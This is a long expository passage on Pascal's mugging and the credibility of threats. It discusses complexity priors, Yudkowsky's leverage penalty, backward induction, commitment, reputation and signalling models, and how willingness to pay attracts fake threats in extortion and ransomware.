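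A complexity prior favours numbers with short descriptions, and 3^^^^3 has a very short one. Suppose that a genuine threatener would name this number with a probability of 2^-30, or about one in a billion. To be as suspicious as possible, suppose that every fake threatener names it. Fakes are then 2^30 times as likely as genuine threateners to say "3^^^^3", so the target should divide the odds that the threat is genuine by 2^30. She can't justify dividing by more than that, because the probability that a fake names the number is already 1. If the odds were 1 in 10^16 before she heard the number, they are now about 1 in 10^25. Dividing 3^^^^3 by 10^25 makes no practical difference to its size.

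The choice of 30 bits is arbitrary, but 1,000 bits would lead to the same result. With ten bits per arrow, as before, a fifth arrow would raise the limit on suspicion only from 2^30 to 2^40.

For suspicion to grow as fast as the threat, genuine threateners would have to name 3^^^^3 only about once in every 3^^^^3 threats. Most numbers of roughly that size are that improbable, because they are patternless strings of digits far too long for the mugger or anyone else to write down. If he names a patternless number he can read out, say one with 40 digits, he is like Laplace's disinterested witness who reports number 79. An honest speaker is very unlikely to name that exact number, but so is a liar, and the two improbabilities largely cancel.

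In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers how large a number has to be to cause this trouble. His mugger asks for five dollars and offers to save lives in return. If he offers to save a googol lives (10^100), the target can reply that a full description of his powers, his world and his reasons would take more than 332 bits. The complexity prior then gives his story a probability below 2^-332, or about 10^-100, so she expects to save less than one life by paying. If he offers to save a googolplex of lives, the same reply fails, because the description would have to take about a googol bits and no story a mugger could tell is anywhere near that complicated. Yudkowsky adds that Bostrom's offer of about 10^18 happy days was never large enough to show the problem, since he would give longer odds than that against a random person having such powers.

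### Could paying cause the harm?

If the argument's last step were sound, it would no longer matter how fast the probabilities fall. An able threatener would be less likely to do the harm after a refusal (*r*) than after a payment (*s*), so the target should refuse no matter how large the threat is.

But the earlier steps don't lead to that conclusion. They suggest that the mugger is a fraud who chose a large number to get money. A fraud without powers will kill nobody, whether she pays or not. The possibility of fraud makes a real threat less likely, but it doesn't make payment dangerous. Payment is dangerous only if there is some chance that the mugger has the powers and would use them against people who pay him, and a motive for exaggerating is not evidence of that. A powerful being who inflates his threat to get five dollars wants her to pay. If he is bluffing, he will do nothing whether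 she pays or refuses, so *r* and *s* are both zero.

The last step works under suitable assumptions. Suppose that for every thousand genuine threateners with such powers there is one sadist who kills people only if his target pays. The sadist always says "3^^^^3", while a genuine threatener says it with a probability of 2^-30. On hearing the number, the target should think the sadist about a million times as likely as a genuine threatener, so she should refuse. This conclusion depends on assuming that sadists are fond of 3^^^^3 and genuine threateners are not. She should pay if the preferences are reversed, and nobody has any evidence about which assumption is correct.

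Those who accept the last step may say that a suspicious enough claim is evidence of its own falsehood, much as a careful search that finds nothing is evidence that there was nothing to find. Laplace's example of a witness who lies six times in ten shows that this is possible, but his example of the witness with the highest ticket shows that a strong interest in lying is not enough to make it happen. For the mugger's threat to be evidence that it is false, people who would really carry it out would have to be less likely to make it than everyone else. But they too have to make some threat to collect their five dollars.

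A target who accepted the last step would also be easy to exploit. The mugger could threaten to kill 3^^^^3 people if she *does* give him five dollars. If she takes such numbers as a sign that the opposite is true, she will conclude that refusing is the dangerous choice and insist on paying him.

### Size penalties

Since suspicion alone doesn't lower the probability fast enough, several people have proposed building the necessary fall into the prior. A size penalty is a rule by which the probability of a claim falls at least as fast as the stakes it asserts grow. (Competition among fakes could also produce one, if targets who pay for large threats attract more of them.)

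The simplest such rule makes the probability at most some constant divided by the stakes, X, written O(1/X). Suppose a stranger asks for £1 today and promises to return £X tomorrow, and his target thinks the probability that he will do so is 0.8/X. She then gives him a 40 per cent chance of returning £2 and an 8 per cent chance of returning £10. Her expected return is always 80p, less than the £1 he wants, so he can't persuade her by promising more.

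Readers of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* discussed several rules of this kind. One proposed that a statement involving a number N should never have a probability above 1/N. Another proposed that probability multiplied by utility must stay below some bound, whatever the agent knows. A critic asked what the bound should be. If it were worth twenty happy years, muggers could keep taking the agent's money until she could barely afford food, but if it were lower, she would probably never save for retirement. The readers then discussed a stricter rule, under which the product has to shrink towards zero as the utility grows.

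Any of these rules would stop the mugger if the agent could adopt it, but she also needs a reason to think the probabilities are so low. One reader doubted that the improbability of magic must be proportional to the good it could do. If our world is a computation, a very simple interference from outside might change much of it.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* indicates how severe the penalty must be. Its proof that the expected utility sum diverges assumes that the prior probability of each hypothesis stays above a positive minimum that a computer could calculate. If the utility function is unbounded, a penalty that makes the sum converge must therefore push some hypotheses below that minimum, whatever formula a programmer uses to set it.

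### Hanson's leverage penalty

Hanson has also suggested a reason for penalising size that has nothing to do with lying, and *Pascal's Muggle* develops it under the name "leverage penalty". If the mugger's story is true, the lives of 3^^^^3 people are at stake and one person is deciding whether to hand over five dollars. Someone who knew only that she was one of these people should be extremely surprised to find herself making the decision.

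Yudkowsky uses this to derive that an agent chosen at random has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people. He counts people as solely responsible for an event if it depends on the decisions of no more than ten people, so an event can have at most ten such people. He also assumes that no more than ten major decisions settle any one person's fate.

As in Laplace's urn, the probability falls in proportion to the number. But Laplace's argument depends on a witness who would gain by lying, while the leverage penalty applies even to claims from people who have nothing to gain. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist's colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and our choices affect whether those descendants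 will ever exist. A physicist who applied the penalty mechanically would have to reject the equations, although suspicion about motives would give him no reason to reject them, since his colleague isn't asking for anything.

No evidence he could gather would change his mind either. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who shows his powers by tearing open the sky, and a target who still refuses because the prior probability of saving a googolplex of people is one in a googolplex. To overcome that prior, she would need about a googol bits of evidence, far more than anyone's senses could deliver in a lifetime. He calls her "Pascal's Muggle", after the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

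The leverage penalty is easier to overcome when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the part of the universe we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The penalty then gives being one of those humans a prior probability of about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain around a million bits per second, so an ordinary look round the room could be enough to convince someone that she is one of them.

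The target can also respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose she gives his offer to save 3^^^3 lives a probability of 1/3^^^3, and then sees the sky open, which she considers a billion times as likely if he is telling the truth as if he is lying. The probability rises to a billion divided by 3^^^3. She multiplies this by 3^^^3 lives and expects to save a billion people, so she hands over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that he is lying. She would do the same if he had offered to save 3^^^4 lives. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious". If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong. He insists, however, that the mugger would have to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

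The leverage penalty depends on the number of people affected, so it does nothing about a mugger who threatens to make one person suffer 3^^^^3 times as badly. Used alone, it can also make paying the original mugger look like a bargain, because if the probability of saving 3^^^3 people is exactly 1/3^^^3, the target expects to save one life for five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with a complexity prior, which is also needed for the expected utility sum to converge. He calls the combination his best current idea, but says the proposal is weak and the problem still wide open.

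With both penalties in place, the mugger can no longer overcome every doubt about his honesty by naming a larger number. Suppose the complexity of his story lowers its probability by a factor of ten billion, and the target would pay up to $5 million to save a life. She should give him five dollars only if she has evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10,000 to 1. In Laplace's example of the highest ticket, the witness's word provided a ratio of only 18 to 1, even though he told the truth nine times in ten. A stranger would have to offer much stronger evidence than his word, and its strength would depend on how easily he could have faked it.

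## Whether the threatener would gain by carrying it out

After the target answers, even a mugger who really has magic powers must decide whether to use them. The target can try to predict that decision by working out what the mugger would gain.

A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* took this approach to an email in which a Nigerian prince promises $Y to anyone who first sends him $5. The reader treated it as a game with two moves. The recipient decides whether to send the $5, and if she does, the prince decides whether to pay her $Y or disappear. He already has her $5, and paying would cost him $Y, so he will disappear. She can foresee this and should keep her money. The reasoning is the same for every value of Y, and the reader thought it resolved the problem of Pascal's mugger without any special correction for large numbers.

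The same method works for a threat. Suppose the writer of the shopkeeper's note would give £5 to avoid going out at night with a brick and risking arrest. The evening can end in four ways:

| Shopkeeper | Writer | Her result | His result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Stays at home | −£20 | +£20 |
| Pays | Breaks the window | −£520 | +£15 |
| Refuses | Stays at home | £0 | £0 |
| Refuses | Breaks the window | −£500 | −£5 |

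Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Whether she has paid or refused, the writer is £5 better off staying at home. The probabilities that he acts after a refusal (*r*) and after a payment (*s*) are therefore both zero, and she should refuse. The price of the window doesn't affect his choice, so the argument appears to justify refusing threats of any size. If he threatened to burn down the whole street, and that also cost him £5, she should still refuse.

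The game has another solution, in which the writer plans to break the window only if she refuses, and she pays. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither could do better by changing plans alone. Since she pays, he never has to break the window. Kamiński (2017) recounts that Thomas Schelling's idea of an "incredible threat" was difficult to formalise, and credits Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame perfection with a formal definition that excludes such cases. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The writer's plan fails this test because he would not want to break the window if she refused.

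### When acting would please him

A writer who enjoys breaking windows would be willing to act, but his threat would raise no more money. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) considers a threatener who can't commit to acting after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If he would lose by acting, he can't extract any money. If he would gain by acting and the game has a fixed number of rounds, he acts and the victim pays nothing. He has already received any payment when he chooses whether to act, so it doesn't change what he would gain by acting. That makes *r* and *s* equal, at 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

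Shavell and Spier find an exception when the game has no fixed end. The victim can then keep making payments, and the threatener holds back because he expects more. The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) calculate how large the payments can be. Suppose breaking the window is worth £30 to the writer, and that he and the shopkeeper both value next week's money at 99 per cent of this week's. Endless payments of slightly over 30p a week are enough to stop him, and she would pay up to £5 a week to avoid losing a £500 window. Any weekly payment between those amounts can prevent the damage, but there is also an equilibrium in which she pays nothing and he breaks the window at once.

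### Why this proves too much

People, including extortionists, sometimes carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off, so the argument from the table can't be taken literally. If it were, a bank clerk should ignore a man with a gun, since shooting her wouldn't get him the money and would make him a murderer. Firms may also carry out threats that hurt them. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) mentions early twentieth-century government studies that found many shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, though it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to scare off others.

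Another reader had a simpler objection to the argument about the Nigerian prince. There is a very slim chance that he is the kind of man who keeps his word even when it costs him money, and in Pascal's mugging a very slim chance can't be treated as zero. The economist Robert Rosenthal proposed a general method that allows for this, in which a player assigns a subjective probability to each of the other player's later choices and reasons backwards from those probabilities.

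The target already uses *r* and *s* in this way. If the shopkeeper thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the writer would act after a refusal, and no chance after a payment, refusing has an expected cost of £5 and she should keep her £20. But if he threatens £5,000 of damage, refusing has an expected cost of £50, and she should pay. Once she allows any chance that he would act against his own interest after a refusal, the size of the threat again affects whether she should pay.

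She needs to look for something he would gain by acting after a refusal but not after a payment. Game theorists have studied three main possibilities: a binding commitment, a reputation and spite.

### Binding himself in advance

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic treatment of how people gain bargaining power by restricting their own choices. In an example from *Schelling on bargaining*, a buyer will pay up to 10,000 for a car and the seller would accept 6,000. The seller agrees to pay a third party 5,000 if he sells for less than 10,000. Any lower price would leave him with less than 5,000, so he would rather keep the car, and the buyer has to pay 10,000 or go without. Union leaders can also restrict their choices by announcing that they will resign if they don't win a rise of 2 euros, and an army can do so by burning the bridge behind it.

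The note's writer could leave £50 with a friend, who will return it if the shopkeeper pays or the window breaks, and will otherwise keep it. If she refuses, breaking the window costs the writer £5 and gets him back £50. If she pays, he gets the £50 back anyway, so breaking the window would only cost him £5. This makes *r* 1 and *s* 0. The threat is genuine, and in this one encounter she should pay.

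The terms have to apply whether she pays or refuses. If the friend returned the £50 only when the window was broken, the writer would have a reason to break it even after she paid, so she would gain nothing by paying.

She also has to know about the arrangement before she answers. The slides add that someone who has managed to announce a commitment should then cut off communication, so that the other side can't announce one of its own. If both commit themselves to incompatible terms, no deal is possible. (A target's own commitment to refuse raises separate questions of policy.)

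As far as anyone can see, Pascal's mugger has no friend holding a deposit. He could claim to have made a binding promise to someone outside the Matrix, but the target would have no more reason to believe this than the rest of his story.

### Acting to impress other people

A threatener who expects to make more threats may carry out this one to influence later targets. Suppose the mugger plans to ask another 100 people for $5 each, and that seeing him punish a refusal would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay. Punishing the refusal would then bring him an extra 100 × 0.10 × $5 = $50, so he would gain by carrying out the threat if it costs him less than that. Harming someone who had paid would make the others less likely to pay, because they would learn that paying doesn't help. Concern for his reputation can therefore both raise *r* and lower *s*.

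Selten (1974) found a difficulty with this in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain has a shop in each of several towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts them both, or share the market. Opening a shop corresponds to refusing a threat, and the price war to the threatened harm. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows that a price war there could not affect what happens in the last, so she expects the chain to share with her too. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so the chain never fights. Selten called the gap between this result and plausible behaviour "disturbing".

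The result depends on everyone being certain that the chain dislikes price wars. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed instead that competitors see a small chance that the chain enjoys them. Suppose each competitor would gain as much from a peaceful opening as she would lose in a price war, so she opens only if the chance of a price war is below one half. If the competitors initially see one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys price wars, and more than ten towns remain, even a chain that dislikes them will fight anyone who opens a shop, so competitors stay away. The chain would fight because giving way once would reveal that it dislikes price wars, and every later competitor would then open a shop.

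Near the end, an ordinary chain starts to give way some of the time. In another of Kreps and Wilson's examples, competitors initially think there is a one in ten chance that the chain enjoys fighting. With three towns left, an ordinary chain fights one time in three. The chance of a price war is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 per cent, so the competitor opens her shop. If the chain does fight, the probability that it enjoys fighting rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. The fight is only weak evidence that the chain enjoys fighting, because an ordinary chain has a reason to pretend that it does.

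Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a firm that competitors suspect might follow a rule of always fighting. Suppose the firm does follow it, and each competitor could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as from a peaceful entry, counting the return from a price war as zero. If competitors initially think the chance that the firm follows the rule is about one in a thousand, at most 4 will challenge it, however many markets it has. If they think the chance is one in a billion, at most 14 will. Very small probabilities can therefore change what people do even without being multiplied by an enormous number.

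Being certain how the threatener feels doesn't protect a target either. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a chain may fight even if every competitor knows it dislikes fighting, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. A shopkeeper could be right that the writer hates breaking windows and still have hers broken, because her neighbours are less sure of it.

### Harm that nobody can see

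Milgrom and Roberts identify two conditions for a reputation to form. People must be unsure about someone's options or motives, and they must be able to observe how he has behaved. The second condition is a serious problem for Pascal's mugger because his victims live in a simulation outside the Matrix, where none of the next 100 people he approaches can look. Those people would be no more likely to pay if he had killed than if he had done nothing. He could tell them he had carried out the threat, but he could say so even if he hadn't. The 10-percentage-point increase in their likelihood of paying therefore falls to zero, and so does his $50 gain, whether he threatened one death or 3^^^^3.

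When someone carries out an ordinary threat, often only part of the audience hears about it. If only 20 of the 100 hear what he did, carrying out the threat is worth $10 to him. Those who hear also need to know whether the victim had paid. A shopkeeper who sees broken windows all along the street, and can't find out which of her neighbours paid, may well conclude that paying is useless.

Carrying out a threat also can't build a reputation if nobody survives to be threatened again. A scientist who threatens to destroy the Earth with a black hole therefore couldn't gain leverage for later demands by doing it, though he might still do it for another reason.

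Other beings like the mugger, outside the Matrix, might still respect him for punishing people who refuse. The target has no evidence either way, so the lack of a known audience lowers her estimate of *r* − *s*, but not to zero.

### Spite

Someone who hates being refused may do the harm for its own sake. If punishing a refusal would give the note's writer £8 worth of satisfaction, he will break the window at a cost of £5. If she pays, he has nothing to avenge and stays at home. The spite has to be aimed at people who refuse, because someone who simply enjoyed breaking windows might break hers even if she paid. A strong dislike of breaking one's word can have the same effect as spite, since keeping one's word after making a threat means acting after a refusal and holding back after a payment.

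Spite doesn't require a third party or an audience, so it explains better than the other two why Pascal's mugger might act. It also exposes a weakness in the argument from backward induction. The note's writer stays at home because breaking the window would cost him £5, but killing people by magic might take no effort. If the mugger would neither lose nor gain anything by acting, he is indifferent, so backward induction doesn't predict what he will do, and the slightest resentment would be enough to make him act.

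The target may reasonably think that such resentment is rare among powerful beings. If resentment adds one in a million to *r* − *s*, the increase is negligible when the threat is to break a window, but not when it is to cause 3^^^^3 deaths.

### Which signals a fake can copy

A threatener who has a reason to act will want the target to know it, but a bluffer will also want her to believe he has a reason to act.

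Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before she acts. In equilibrium he reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and his messages are, in a sense, more informative when the two people's preferences are more similar. A passer-by who tells the shopkeeper that her window catch is loose probably wants what she wants. The note's writer wants her £20 whether he is serious or joking, so either way he will choose the words most likely to get it. She therefore learns little from his fierce wording beyond the fact that he has made the demand.

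Leaving a brick by the flowerpot takes little more effort than talking. If jokers discover that a brick makes people take a threat seriously, they will leave bricks as often as serious writers do. The brick will then be no evidence either way, and the shopkeeper's estimate of the chance that the threat is serious will return to her original 2 per cent.

Suppose instead that the writer burns a £10 note and encloses the ashes. Kartik points out in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that burning money costs every sender the same, whatever he privately knows, so a joker would also burn £10 to get £20. The ashes can distinguish a serious writer from a joker only if the serious writer has more to gain from being believed. This is more plausible between governments, since a state that cares more about a territory should be willing to spend more to keep a rival out.

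*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a state's leaders to make a threat credible. They can sink costs by spending money before the other side responds, for instance on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon finds it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to apply in every real case.

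Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war. Slantchev's model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) includes both effects, and bluffing can occur in equilibrium. Even an expensive and useful preparation may therefore come from someone who would back down.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) used experiments to compare how credible people find signals that involve sunk costs, tied hands and two other kinds of cost. "Installment costs" are fixed costs that fall due later. "Reducible costs" are ones the sender has already paid but can offset by carrying out his threat, as the note's writer could with his £50 deposit. High costs of all four kinds made a threat more credible, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. The experiments measured whether people believed the signals, not whether they were right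 to.

A demonstration of power is much harder to copy, because a man without magic can't tear open the sky. It is therefore strong evidence about *a*, the probability that the threatener is able to act. But a powerful being who is bluffing could give the same demonstration, so it may be no evidence about *r* − *s*.

One proposal from online discussion of the mugging is to ask the mugger to simulate a single amoeba before considering his threat. If nine in ten genuine threateners with powers would do it, his failure should cut the odds that he is one of them by a factor of ten. This is a sensible precaution against ordinary frauds, but a mugger can still offset it by naming a larger number.

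Evidence about *r* and *s* has to show what the writer does after a refusal and after a payment. He could give the shopkeeper the names of neighbours who refused him and lost their windows, and of others who paid and kept theirs. A fake could claim credit for windows broken by a storm, so she should check whether the neighbours received their notes before the windows broke. If they did, a fake could have produced the same record only by carrying out the threats himself.

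### Questions for the target

A target can ask four questions about the threatener's incentives. The answers for the two main examples are quite different.

| Question | The note's writer | Pascal's mugger |
|---|---|---|
| Has he shown that he can do it? | Hardly necessary, since anyone can throw a brick | No |
| What would acting cost him? | About £5 | Unknown, and possibly nothing |
| Who would know that he had acted? | Anyone who walks past the shop | Nobody the target knows of |
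| Could they tell whether the target had paid? | Only if she or the writer told them | No |

If the writer is making the same demand of other shops and their owners talk to one another, he has an audience and could have a reason to act. If hers is the only shop he has written to, he has no reputation to protect by acting, and she should look for a commitment or a grudge instead. The mugger fails three of the four tests and might pass the other. If he threatened an ordinary harm, an ordinary person would be right to ignore him on this basis.

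The answers can mislead her if the threatener doesn't act on his real interests. Milgrom and Roberts note that a firm may misjudge how its rivals will respond, or may consist of many people whose joint decisions don't follow any single set of preferences. A man who wrongly believes that the whole town will hear about the window has the same motive to break it as one who is right. So the target has to judge what the threatener thinks he would gain, which is harder to observe than the size of his audience.

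The checklist can also fail when a commitment is hidden. Milgrom and Roberts allow that a firm might have committed itself to fight without its competitors being sure that it has. If the note's writer has left £50 with his friend but forgets to mention it, the shopkeeper will see no reason for him to carry out the threat and will refuse to pay. He will then break the window to get his deposit back, leaving them both worse off than if she had known and paid. Such cases should be uncommon, because anyone who binds himself has good reason to prove it to the target. The shopkeeper can therefore treat the lack of proof as evidence that there is no deposit. This evidence is weaker with Pascal's mugger, since a being from outside the Matrix might have no way to prove that he had bound himself.

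## How willingness to pay attracts fake threats

The shopkeeper estimated that 2 per cent of threatening notes are serious from what she knew of other notes. But people decide whether to send fake threats partly by how much they expect to make. In an online discussion of Pascal's mugging, one contributor remarked that someone who pays muggers will face fake muggers. If so, the share of genuine threats depends on how targets usually respond.

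A simple model shows how this could work. It is a constructed illustration with invented figures, though it has several published relatives.

Suppose a city has one genuine threatener. He demands $100, does $10,000 of damage if the target refuses, and does nothing if she pays. Anyone else can spend $1 to send a fake demand that targets can't tell from his, but fakers never do any damage. As before, D is the demand and H the threatened harm. Let *c* be the cost of faking and *g* the share of demands that are genuine. A target who refuses expects to lose *g* × H, so she should pay if *g* is greater than D/H, which is 1 per cent here.

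At first there are no fakers, so every target pays. A faker can then spend $1 to collect $100, which attracts people to faking. When there are 9 fakers, one demand in ten is genuine. Refusing has an expected cost of $1,000, so targets still pay. They keep paying until there are 99 fakers, when refusing has an expected cost of exactly $100, the same as paying, and targets are indifferent between the two. If any more fakers joined, all the targets would refuse and every faker would lose $1.

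The number of fakers stays at 99 only if faking no longer makes a profit. A faker breaks even if he has a 1 per cent chance of collecting $100, so targets must pay 1 per cent of the time. Nobody has to choose at random for this to happen. Perhaps one target in a hundred is nervous and always pays, while the rest never do. In general,

genuine share = D/H, and probability of payment = *c*/D.

Now suppose the threat is to do $1,000,000 of damage. The genuine share falls to one in 10,000, and targets still pay 1 per cent of the time. The harm is a hundred times larger and the threat is a hundredth as credible, so refusing still has an expected cost of $100. A size penalty has the same effect, but here the target doesn't need an unusual prior, only the knowledge that large threats attract more fakers when people are willing to pay.

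The cost of faking doesn't affect the number of fakes. If it fell to 10 cents, there would still be 99 fakes for each genuine threat of $10,000, but targets would pay only one time in a thousand.

The fakers make nothing on average, but they greatly harm the targets. Out of 100 demands, targets pay about one, which costs them $100. They refuse the genuine threatener 99 times in 100, which costs them an expected $9,900. The total is $10,000, the same as if they never paid anyone. Without fakers, they could have paid the genuine threatener $100 and avoided the damage. The genuine threatener's expected income also falls, from $100 to $1, so he has a good reason to drive the fakers away.

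### Bluffs, false identities and protection money

The same reasoning applies to bluffing in poker. Suppose a player bets $100 when there is already $100 in the pot, and he has either the winning hand or nothing. His opponent must risk $100 for a chance to win $200. She should call if more than a third of his bets are bluffs and fold if fewer are. If he never bluffed, she would always fold, and he could then profit by bluffing. So he should bluff in a third of these bets.

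*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) applies this structure to people who pretend to belong to a group, such as teenagers who use fake driving licences to buy alcohol. Suppose that checking a licence costs a shop $1 in time and awkwardness, that selling to a minor costs it $50 on average in fines and lost business, and that a check catches four out of five fakes. Checking is worthwhile if more than one customer in 40 has a fake licence. If fewer do, clerks stop checking and more teenagers try it, so the share settles at one in 40. Fearon points out that this share doesn't depend on how badly the teenagers want alcohol. It depends only on what fakes and checks cost the shop and how often checks catch fakes.

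If the cost of selling to a minor rises to $500, the share of fakes falls to one in 400. Higher stakes reduce faking here because the clerk loses more by accepting a fake, which makes her more careful. In the model of threats, higher stakes increase faking. The target loses more if she refuses a genuine threat, so she is more willing to pay, and more fakers can profit before she stops paying.

These models are better at predicting the direction of a change than exact frequencies. Fearon notes that the United States audits only about one tax return in 130. For that rate to make taxpayers indifferent about cheating, most of them would have to think that getting caught was about 130 times as bad as cheating was good. He suspects the rate is low because audits are unpopular and Congress doesn't want many of them.

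Extortion is a closer parallel. Smith and Varese (2001), in *Payment, Protection and Punishment*, model business owners who pay the Mafia because they fear punishment. Their willingness to pay encourages other criminals to pose as Mafiosi. Owners try to filter out these fakers by sometimes refusing to pay, but they also refuse some real Mafiosi, who punish them to restore their own reputation. Once owners are frightened again, the fakers return. In the simple model, the number of fakers stabilizes, but Smith and Varese expect the cycle of refusals and violence to continue indefinitely.

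*The Extortion Relationship* (2016), a study by researchers in Surrey and Belfast, simulates this on a computer. Owners face a demand for 100 and possible damage of 1,000,000, the same ratio as in the larger threat above. They pay as long as they think the chance of punishment is at least one in 10,000. An owner who has just been punished is certain that refusing would bring another punishment. Her estimate then falls by about 9 per cent with each step that passes without one, so she starts refusing again after about a hundred steps.

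Adding fakers to the simulation made owners more likely to resist, because many owners lived where only fakers operated and found that nobody punished them for refusing. When owners could also see what happened to their neighbours, fakers could benefit from punishments that real Mafiosi carried out nearby. After 1,000 steps, the fakers were on average between 1.2 and 101.7 times as rich as the Mafiosi, who had to pay for the punishments. The researchers fixed the number of fakers in advance, so the simulation shows how fakers affect willingness to pay, but not how that willingness attracts them. The lack of newcomers also helps explain why these fakers got rich, while those in the simple model only break even.

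Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays, involves a different sort of fake. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, distinguish hackers who unlock the files after payment from hackers who take the money and do nothing. The second group does real harm, but paying them doesn't undo it. A victim who has no other way to recover her files should pay if the probability that the hacker will unlock them exceeds the ransom divided by the files' value, which is again D/H. The model takes the victim's belief about that probability as given and doesn't explain where it comes from. Fang and colleagues conclude that fake ransomware may be more common than people expect, because it can be very profitable.

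### What happens when nobody pays

If paying attracts fakers, refusing should drive them away. Suppose everyone in the city stops paying. Fakers then lose a dollar on each demand, so they begin to give up. When 90 of the 99 have left, one demand in ten is genuine, and refusing a demand has an expected cost of $1,000. When all 99 have left, every demand is genuine.

This puts the targets in an awkward position. The more reliably they refuse, the more likely the next threat is to be genuine, and the stronger the case for paying it. A target who considers only the demand in front of her should pay $100 to avoid $10,000 of damage. If enough of her neighbours do the same, the fakers will come back. (Refusing may still be the better policy if it also discourages genuine threateners, which the model excludes by fixing their number.)

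*The Extortion Relationship* describes a similar result in Smith and Varese's model. When a strong police presence is highly likely, owners never pay and fakers don't make demands. Only real Mafiosi do, but the owners are still right to refuse, because the police usually prevent the Mafiosi from punishing them. Without the fakers, a threat is more likely to come from a real Mafioso, but he is no more likely to carry it out.

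Some people would still make fake threats even if nobody paid. Fang and colleagues mention Reveton, a family of ransomware that used victims' computers to mine Bitcoin and steal Bitcoin wallets. The ransom was not its main purpose, so refusing to pay would not have made it unprofitable. The shopkeeper's jokers may not want money either. If there are 19 jokers for every serious writer, only 5 per cent of threatening notes will be serious, even on a street where nobody pays.

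Fakers may also become genuine threateners. In *The Extortion Relationship*, Smith and Varese extend their model to two rounds and find that under some conditions even fakers punish a refusal, because doing so may persuade the owner to pay next time. Someone who punishes refusals and leaves payers alone is making a genuine threat, whether or not he belongs to the Mafia. Willingness to pay can therefore attract people who start out pretending and end up doing real damage.

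### When the model breaks down

The genuine share can fall to D/H only if there are enough fakers. Suppose the threat is to do $1,000,000 of damage, but only 999 people are willing to fake it. One demand in a thousand is then genuine, so refusing has an expected cost of $1,000 and everyone should pay. Each faker makes a profit of $99, which lasts because nobody else is willing to fake the threat. The corresponding case in Fearon's model is a society with so few potential mimics that checking for them isn't worth the trouble.

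Pascal's mugger, who threatens 3^^^^3 deaths, is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose there is one genuine mugger on Earth, and each of the other eight billion people makes one fake threat. A target should then pay five dollars only if she values averting the harm at more than about $40 billion. If everyone made a new fake threat every second for eighty years, that threshold would rise to about $10^20. If there were also only one chance in a trillion that a genuine mugger existed, it would rise to about $10^32. The harm of 3^^^^3 deaths would still be far above the threshold. Competition among fakers can explain why people should doubt a threat to destroy a city, but there could never be enough fakers to explain why they should doubt the mugger's threat.

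The model also assumes that faking a threat is cheap. If sending a convincing fake demand for $100 cost more than $100, nobody would do it, even if every target paid. A demand that only a genuine threatener could make for less than $100 would therefore be believable.

In practice, some people can fake a threat more cheaply than others. Suppose the first 99 fakers can each do it for $1 or less, but the 9,999th would need $40, perhaps because he has more to lose if the police catch him. Targets must then pay 40 per cent of the time to attract enough fakers to the $1,000,000 threat, compared with 1 per cent for the $10,000 threat. The larger threat is still less credible, but it succeeds more often, and the fakers with lower costs now make a profit.

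A threat that nobody has made before is harder to assess. No fakers have yet seen anyone pay for it, so the target can't assume that they have already driven the genuine share down to D/H. One participant in another online discussion said that he would refuse ordinary muggers because paying would invite more of them, but would probably give in to one who appeared out of thin air, since that was unlikely to happen again. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of attracting future fakers. But the person making the threat may have invented it because he expected it to work, in which case the first example is already a fake. The target has to rely on her prior, which the model does little to determine.

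Even when a threat is common, people may take a long time to learn how many are fake. Fearon simulates officials who check more people when they find too many mimics and fewer when they find too few, while the mimics respond to how often officials checked in the previous period. The numbers soon settle down unless the officials adjust so much that they keep overshooting. But this assumes that officials know how good they are at catching mimics. As Fearon says, a successful mimic usually leaves no trace, so officials may overestimate their own skill and check too little. A target who pays has a similar problem. Nothing happens to her afterwards whether the threat was real or fake, so she can't tell which it was. She learns more by refusing, but if the threat is real, someone may break her window.

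Finally, fakers respond to what they think a target will do. If the shopkeeper decides never to pay but nobody knows it, she will receive as many fake notes as her neighbours. If she is willing to pay on a street with a reputation for refusing, most of the notes she gets may be genuine, and paying could be worth the money until people learn that she pays. She therefore can't judge a note's credibility from her own policy alone, and needs to know what policy the writer thought she had when he chose her.

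### Why a fraudster might want to sound implausible

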